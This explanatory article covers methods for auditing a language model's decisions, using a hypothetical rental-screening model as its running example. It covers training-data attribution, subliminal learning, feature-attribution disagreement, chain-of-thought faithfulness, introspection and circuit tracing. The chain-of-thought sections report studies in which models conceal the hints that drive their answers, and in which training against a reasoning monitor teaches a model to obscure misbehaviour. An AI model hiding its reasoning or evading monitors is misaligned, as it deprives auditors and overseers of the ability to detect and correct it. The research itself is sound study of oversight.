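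The best methods did this well for sentences such as "There are few cars", where up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the right pattern. The figure was at most 51 percent for two other patterns and 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", which keyword search found perfectly. For facts, it reached 35 percent on one collection of text and 26 percent on Wikipedia.

Many of the apparent misses were related to the question. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences under one method mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may have influenced the model, but they don't show an auditor where it read that Paris is the capital of France.

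The Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported right. After the researchers removed the sentences that linked the two parts of each fact and retrained the model, it failed on only 261 of them. It may have inferred the others from related text, or the filter may have missed some mentions. If a model can learn a fact that no document states, there may be no responsible document to find.

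These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion word-pieces, and the team trained each version only once. The study still suggests a practical approach for auditors, because NIST's recommendation concerns subsets of training data, not single examples. If the auditor suspects the landlords' forum, the supplier can train one comparison model without it. Leaving out pre-training data means paying for a second full run, but leaving out the supplier's 40,000 worked examples of tenancy decisions means repeating only the last stage, which the supplier could afford to do several times with different seeds. Influence scores would help to choose which subsets to test.

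Without such a test, attribution scores can be misused. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data. For example, a supplier that wants to blame a public website for its model's behaviour might find a method that attributes the behaviour to that site. Auditors could reduce this risk by choosing the method before they see any results.

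### Searching for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe *OLMoTrace* as the first system to trace a language model's output to its full training data in real time. It searches the data rather than estimating influence. It works with Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion word-pieces, from both pre-training and post-training.

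Ai2's OLMoTrace looks for stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Searching every document would take too long, so Ai2 prepares an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. The software discards matches that are part of a longer match and keeps the stretches that are long or contain rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. On 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 word-pieces, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

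When an OLMo model correctly solved a math competition problem, a search of its training data found one line of its calculation verbatim in the post-training data. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the search found web pages with the same words, and the user could judge how reliable those pages were. A developer that keeps its training data secret could run the same search privately and show an auditor the results.

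But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the output, or even as evidence supporting it. Suppose the rental model writes "the applicant has no rental history" and OLMoTrace finds those words in ten documents. The model may have learned the phrase from thousands of other pages, and may have learned to refuse such applicants from pages that word it differently. It could also have put the phrase together from common words and produced the same sentence without any of the ten documents. The search shows that the text was available to the model, which is useful in a dispute over copying, but it doesn't show whether the output would have been different without that text.

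The absence of a match proves equally little. The science fiction passage that Grosse and colleagues linked to the shutdown answer shared few words with it, so a search for identical text would probably have missed it. Small edits can also defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven word-pieces, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source first far less often than a competing method did. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many other documents also contained.

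### When the data look harmless

An auditor with access to all the data could also read it or screen it with software. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, an expert reader could at least have noticed that the code was insecure. Researchers reported in 2025 that a small number of poisoned documents can change a model's behaviour even when the rest of its training data is enormous, so an auditor who read only a sample would probably miss them. In other cases, an auditor could read all the data and find nothing wrong.

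Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one such effect subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats" and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student often named cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but only for a few animals in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

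Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on Qwen with 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. The result depended on the wording around the question. During fine-tuning, each example began with a standard instruction telling the student that it was Qwen. When they removed that instruction before asking about animals, the student named wolves only 12.9 percent of the time. They found no effect for dolphins, and none in Llama 3.1, another open-weight model.

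Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how they fine-tuned the student. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The preference transferred best when this set was of moderate size, and did not transfer when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

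In the original paper's experiments, the effect also failed when the teacher and student had started training from different random parameters. The paper gives a mathematical argument for why a shared start should matter. If the two models began as copies, a step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move its parameters in the teacher's direction, including those that affect which animals it favors.

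Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disputed both conditions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all its parameters. They also found it between models with different starting points, though it was usually much weaker. The table shows their results for Pythia models trained on lists of numbers. A student counts as affected if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher.

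| Teacher and student | Affected students | Median gain among affected students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it made a large difference in this experiment. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much fine-tuning that the student's general language ability got worse, which a commercial developer would probably notice.

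Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers. They counted how often the biased teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these lists passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference, compared with 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. The numbers themselves have no apparent connection to an animal, but an auditor could in principle detect the shift in frequencies by comparing the lists with ones from an unbiased version of the teacher.

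Developers now also use a post-training method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would have given to each next word-piece. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the animal and related words, yet the preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. It fell sharply when they excluded the names of animals from the teacher's probabilities. Much of the signal was therefore in the probabilities, which developers may not keep, so an auditor might have only the student's own text to read.

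Subliminal learning also limits what attribution can explain. In the original experiment, even a perfect method would trace the student model's preference for cats to rows of digits. The auditor would still need to know which model produced the digits and what instruction it had received. If the rental supplier used another company's model to write its 40,000 worked examples, the collection might pass on a preference even if each example looked fair to a reader.

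Testing the teacher for that preference would help but may not be enough. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a liking for bears at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups showed about the same preference for bears, but the second group passed on considerably more of it. An auditor might therefore also have to examine the teacher's training data.

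## Explaining an output without opening the model

The rental agency pays for access to the model. It sends applications to the supplier's server and receives text, but it cannot see the training data or the parameters. An auditor working for the agency has the same black-box access. To explain a refusal, the auditor can change parts of the application and calculate how much each part contributed, or read the reasons the model generates. Either method can produce a clear explanation that is false, so the auditor has to check its faithfulness, which NIST calls explanation accuracy.

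### Scores for parts of the input

A widely used method called LIME sends the model many altered copies of an application, each with some details removed, and records the probability of refusal for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, with one number for each detail, which is that detail's score. LIME gives the most weight to the copies most like the original, because the formula only has to imitate the model for applications close to that one.

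Another method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose the rental model gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of refusal when its input includes both her income and her rental history. The probability is 0.5 with her income alone, 0.4 with her rental history alone, and 0.2 with neither. Together, the two details raise the probability by 0.7, which SHAP divides between them.

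How much each detail adds depends on which one comes first.

| Order | Income adds | Rental history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rental history first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so income gets 0.4 and rental history gets 0.3. For an application with *n* details, the score of detail *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

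The sum covers every set of details *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of refusal when the model receives only the details in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the details in *S* come before *i*.

Other methods turn the same four probabilities into different scores. Suppose LIME gives each copy with one detail removed half the weight of the full application, and the copy with both removed a quarter of it. Its best-fitting formula then scores income at 0.43 and rental history at 0.33. A third method might remove one detail at a time from the full application and use the drop in probability as the score, which is 0.5 for income and 0.4 for rental history.

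None of these scores is wrong. Income alone adds 0.3 and rental history alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.7, so 0.2 of the increase appears only when the input includes both. Each method has its own rule for splitting that 0.2.

### Why free text strains the method

An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every possible set of details, and *n* details have 2^*n* sets. For a form with 20 fields, that is about a million queries. Scoring each word in a 300-word letter from an employer would take about 2 × 10^90 queries, which no computer could handle. Software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

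If the supplier's server returns words without their probabilities, the auditor also has to estimate each probability by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers, an estimate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.1, which is about as large as the difference between 0.4 and 0.3.

Text also has no natural way to represent a missing word. If the auditor deletes "never" from "she has never missed a payment", the model receives a letter with the opposite meaning. Replacing the word with a blank or a random word creates yet another letter. Even on a form, an empty field can carry information. If the rental model treats a blank income field as a sign of concealment, the probability of 0.4 "with rental history alone" already includes the effect of that blank.

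Finally, the methods need an output that is a single number. The probability of "Refuse" works, but the model may instead write a 200-word letter to the applicant. The probability of that exact letter is tiny, and a refusal in slightly different words would count as a different output. The auditor could have someone label each letter as a refusal or an acceptance and score the label, but the scores would then explain only the decision, not the reasons in the letter.

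### What the scores leave open

An applicant usually wants to know how a change, such as a higher income, would affect the result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some of the most popular attribution scores may answer such questions no better than random guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as the training examples. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate effects, each detail gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients and therefore requires more than query access.

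Suppose a model uses only an applicant's income to predict the probability of refusal. For an applicant who earns $3,000 a month, the probability is 0.7, while the average over all applicants is 0.5. Because income is the only detail, completeness fixes its score at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The score is the same whether her probability at $3,200 would be 0.6 or 0.8, as long as the average stays at 0.5, so she can't tell from it whether earning $3,200 would help.

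Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when a model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, any score can occur with any behaviour near the applicant. A positive score therefore does not show that increasing the detail would increase the output, and a score of zero does not show that the detail has no effect. They cite a study of clinical trials in which scores near zero were read this way, as a sign that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to patients' survival.

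The theorem concerns what a user can conclude from the scores without knowing more about the model, and the scores might be more reliable for real models than for the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They checked whether the scores could show if raising or lowering a detail would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the detail at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, and two simple gradient methods could do better on tables but not on images.

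Scoring details in groups may help with some of this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that single scores fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated details, and shows that scoring whole groups can succeed in such cases. In the rental example, giving income and rental history a joint score of 0.7 would avoid dividing the 0.2 that depends on both.

### When methods disagree

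People who use these methods at work often find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

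The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For a small network that sorted news stories by topic, the team compared the 11 words each method ranked highest in a sentence. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 percent of those words. Agreement also depended on the size of the unit being scored. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both scored large patches instead of single pixels.

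In a separate survey, 86 percent of responses showed that people either settled such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. This is a poor basis for an audit because a company could pick the method that makes its model look best, as it could with training data attribution. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that LIME and SHAP can be used for "fair washing", or making an unfair model appear fair.

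Those who still use the scores tend to make modest claims about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes no side in the dispute over their value and treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. It also proposes training models so that different methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

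Scores can help an auditor decide what to test first, but the test itself can be more direct. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then query the model repeatedly. For the applicant who earns $3,000, the auditor would resubmit her application with incomes from $2,800 to $3,400, leave everything else unchanged, and record how often the model refuses. The auditor can then answer her question without a theory of how to divide credit among the inputs. The results apply only to the changes the auditor tried, and they don't show how the model uses her income.

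### Reasons before and after the verdict

The auditor can also ask the model why it refused. The stated reason can have influenced the refusal only if the model wrote the reason first. If the model writes "Refuse" and then "The applicant has no rental history", both may have the same cause inside the model, or the model may have produced a plausible reason for a verdict it had already written.

Many recent models write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it can influence the answer, but it doesn't always. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Lanham and colleagues cut off or altered the reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. Even a chain of thought that influences the answer can omit other things that influenced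 it.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually look for such omissions by adding a hint to a question. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.

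Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. By Young's account, they gave models cues, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues. These models had not been trained to reason at length before answering.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that did have such training. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a long, detailed explanation was not necessarily complete. Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding models for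 correct answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

### Results from newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Using a Claude model as the judge, Young found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

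These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but the experiments are hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier one. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The choice of judge also matters greatly. Young scored the same cases with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found an acknowledgement.

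| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Most of the gap for the professor's opinion probably comes from different definitions of acknowledgement. The phrase search accepted any mention of a professor's belief, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. An auditor who reports that a model "disclosed" a factor should therefore specify whether the model mentioned the factor or acknowledged relying on it.

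Using a rough keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the hint and suppress it in the answer, although the final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention it. Either way, a tenant who receives only the final text would miss most of the disclosures.

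In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, because a model that doesn't know the answer may have a good reason to take a hint. They also subtracted the rate at which the model chose the hinted option without a hint. A simple hint, which placed a wrong answer in a tag near the question, made every model more likely to choose that answer. Hidden use of the hint exceeded the chance rate by 3 percentage points in two open models and by 38 points in GPT-5.5.

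Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints more often than any other model but was in the middle of the range for concealing it. GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often, but its reasoning was the least likely to reveal it. An auditor needs both rates, because even a low rate of following hints would matter to tenants if the reasoning never revealed it.

### Cues that arrive in documents

In these experiments the hint comes with the question, but the rental model might retrieve bank statements and emails through software tools, and their contents might affect its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models. Their cues revealed a user's preference, for example that the user was politically conservative. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others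 left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

The team looked at answers that matched the preference and counted how often the chain of thought contained a decision to adapt the answer to it. On all 15 models, this happened less often when the cue came through a tool than through a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since the team compared each one with only one answer given without the cue. That would affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between identical cues in different places.

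Instructions did not reliably close the gap. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source, the gap narrowed for seven of them. For Qwen 3.5, this was mostly because hidden use of cues in the user's message increased, rather than because hidden use of cues from tools fell. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

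An auditor can also test explanations without planting a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For instance, an auditor could ask the rental model whether applicant A is a safer tenant than applicant B, and then whether B is safer than A. If it answers yes both times with different arguments, at least one argument does not explain the answer, though the test doesn't reveal the true reason. The study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

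### Tasks that require written reasoning

A serious reply to these results, which Dhoot and colleagues attribute to a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, is that harder tasks are different. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, because the hint requires no working out. But a model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each word-piece. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write out intermediate steps and use them as input, and a reader can see those steps. Emmons and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini models with hints that the model had to decode by calculation. The models followed these hints at close to the chance rate, and when they did follow one, they often revealed it.

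Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider range of models. Hidden use of complex hints fell close to the chance rate in most of them. In GPT-5.5, it was 5 percentage points above chance, compared with 38 for simple hints. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but its reasoning almost always disclosed this. Hidden use was furthest above chance in Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, but that model received a different kind of complex hint from the others. The experiment cannot show whether a model did not use a hint because it could not decode it or because it was less likely to use it after reasoning explicitly.

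Which tasks need written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared each model's accuracy at decoding hints with and without a chain of thought. Most models needed the written steps to decode hints that involved multiplying large numbers. The steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. An auditor therefore can't assume that a task that requires written reasoning from one model will require it from another.

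The models often wrote out their use of a complex hint even when they could have decoded it silently. This is encouraging, but it means that some of this disclosure is a habit that further training could change. Dhoot and colleagues found such a change across checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 3 model. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the model followed simple hints most often and was also most open about doing so. Its written reasoning often reached the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and stated that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, the model followed hints less often but concealed their influence more. It tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. The final stage, reinforcement learning, did not restore the earlier openness.

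For the rental agency, the argument from necessity offers less protection than it might seem. A model would probably have to write down some of its plan for an elaborate fraud, but it can mark down applicants with foreign surnames without a plan. It needs only an association between a name and a verdict, much like a simple hint. The model can therefore easily leave out of its reasoning the kind of fault that a discrimination lawyer most wants to find. The auditor can test for it more directly by changing the surname and resubmitting the application.

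The argument matters more to people who monitor models for dangerous plans. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues propose reading a model's reasoning to detect harmful intent before the model acts. Gizmodo describes a paper from that year, apparently the same one, that calls this opportunity valuable but "fragile". It is a concern partly because developers can damage this opportunity by accident. Dhoot and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to obscure that reasoning while it continues to misbehave. A developer who wants readable reasoning therefore has to be careful about rewarding reasoning that looks good. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

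### Can a model observe its own workings?

Asking a model why it refused an applicant assumes that it has some access to what happened inside it. Hint experiments can show that an explanation is incomplete, but they can't show whether an accurate explanation draws on the model's internal activity. A model might correctly state that landlords care about rental history because this appears often in its training data, even if it has no information about its own decision.

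In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) examined this by changing the internal activity of Claude models. He obtained a pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

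In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so before the injected pattern had affected its written answer in a way that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time with the most favourable settings. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. Even in the successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected the injection and named the concept. The model may have invented any further description of what the thought was like.

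In another experiment, closer to the auditor's problem, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model's reply described the word as an accident. He then repeated the test but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that word. This time the reply described the word as intentional. The model's account evidently depended on its earlier internal activity, but it was false, because Lindsey had written the word.

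Later studies question what the models were detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an injected pattern is also unusual, so a model could answer correctly just by noticing something odd. They added trials in which a prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The team could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey studied because outsiders cannot change those models' internal activity.

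According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something abnormal has happened but cannot identify the concept. Results also change with the wording of the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in open-weight Qwen and Llama models. Giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, but such information helped a Qwen model.

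Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learned to predict labels derived from its own internal activity. A simple classifier predicted the labels just as well from the input words alone. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the accuracy of the model they tested fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. The model in the original experiments therefore did not need to observe its own activity to succeed.

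Some evidence is more favourable. In a 2025 experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately, and the controls made it unlikely that they had inferred the weights from the input. A rental model with this ability could tell an auditor how much weight it usually gives income relative to rental history. But the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about their habits, which need not explain a particular refusal. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations.

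Singh and colleagues conclude that even a perfect score on such tests would not prove that a model monitors itself. A simple rule that reported an injection whenever internal activity exceeded a threshold would give the same answers. They argue that researchers need evidence about the mechanism that produces the report to distinguish the two.

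## Reading the computation inside the model

Evidence about a model's mechanism has to come from inside the model. Suppose the rental supplier gives the auditor full white-box access, with all the parameters and with software that records the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it calculates while processing an application. The auditor still can't look up the cause of a refusal, because hardly any of these numbers represent something a person would recognise.

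A language model processes text in layers. For each word-piece it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier word-pieces. Other layers consist of neurons, each of which turns a weighted sum of the list into one number. An auditor might hope to find one neuron for "no rental history" and another for "foreign surname", and then check which pushes the model towards "Refuse".

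### Many concepts in the same neurons

A neuron rarely responds to just one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and proper names, depending on the context. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic and Harvard reported that some neurons do match a single concept, but that this seems rare in large language models.

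Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts.

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No rental history | 1 | 0 |
| Owns a pet | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Self-employed | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If owning a pet is the only concept that applies to an applicant, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87). To read off a concept, the next layer multiplies the activity by that concept's pattern, entry by entry, and adds the results. This gives 1 for the pet and −0.5 for each of the others. If the layer replaces negative results with zero, it recovers the facts exactly. But if the applicant also has no rental history, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer gets 0.5 for each of these two concepts instead of 1.

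Such interference does little harm if the concepts seldom occur together. If each occurs in one passage in 1,000, independently of the other, both occur in one passage in a million. The researchers gave a toy network five concepts but room for only two. When the concepts were often active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. It stored more of them, with some interference, when they were rare. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes such a network as a compressed version of a much larger one in which every neuron would have a single meaning.

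*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that neurons with several meanings also appear in networks with spare capacity, so such a neuron does not prove that a network is short of space. For instance, two neurons could store two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron would respond to both concepts, but the concepts would not interfere with each other. Superposition also depends on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the network's activity, which may not be true of every concept a model uses.

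In either case, a single neuron is the wrong unit for an auditor to study. The pattern for "no rental history" may involve hundreds of neurons, each of which also contributes to other patterns.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these patterns. It rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a weighted sum of a few features:

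*x* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *e*

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers for one word-piece, and *b* is a constant list. Each *d* is one feature's fixed pattern, and each *f* is that feature's strength, which is never negative. The error, *e*, is the part of *x* that the features do not reproduce.

To calculate each strength, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of *x* and sets the result to zero if it is too low. In a common version, researchers train the autoencoder to minimise

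‖*e*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part penalises error and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers choose *λ*, and a higher value gives a shorter list of features but a larger error. For the rental application, the result might be 3.1 times a feature for empty fields, plus 1.8 times one for tenancies, plus 0.4 times one for parents, plus an error.

People, or another language model, name the autoencoder's features by reading the passages in which each feature is most active and describing what they have in common. A name can be wrong or incomplete. In one experiment at Anthropic, researchers grouped several features under "Michael Jordan", including one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "missing documents" should therefore read the passages that activate it, including some that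 activate it only weakly.

### From features to a circuit

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affected the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing that follows how features affect one another (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The first step is to build a replacement model, in which features take the place of the neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. Each feature takes its input from the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

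Ameisen and colleagues built transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For the small model, the replacement model chose the same next word-piece as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. The team excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They add back the error at every point and fix the attention at the values it had in the original. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They then draw a graph that connects the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The number on each connection is

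*effect* = *activity of the source feature* × *weight from source to target*

and the numbers arriving at a feature add up to the input that determines its activity. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the least important parts, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then group features with similar roles by hand.

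The replacement may produce the same output as the original model in a different way, so the graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by intervening in the original model. The simplest case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku led from Dallas to Texas and then, together with "capital", to Austin. It also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

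A medical example is closer to a decision about a person. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and blood pressure features contributed most to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt did not name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the other candidate diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. An auditor of the rental model would similarly want to identify an intermediate step and show that removing it changes the verdict.

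### How the model adds 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, most people who learned addition at school add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but by a different method.

Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active to understand its role. Some features responded to one exact number, others to a last digit or a rough size. In the graph for 36 + 59, these features form parallel routes.

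When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which feeds another for a sum near 92. A second route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature, which is active when the model adds such a pair and which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

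The results of the interventions were largely consistent with this account. When the team suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened but the approximate route stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from that number, because the same reasoning would predict 92 when the 9 is suppressed, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for approximate size damaged the approximate route but did not affect the last digit.

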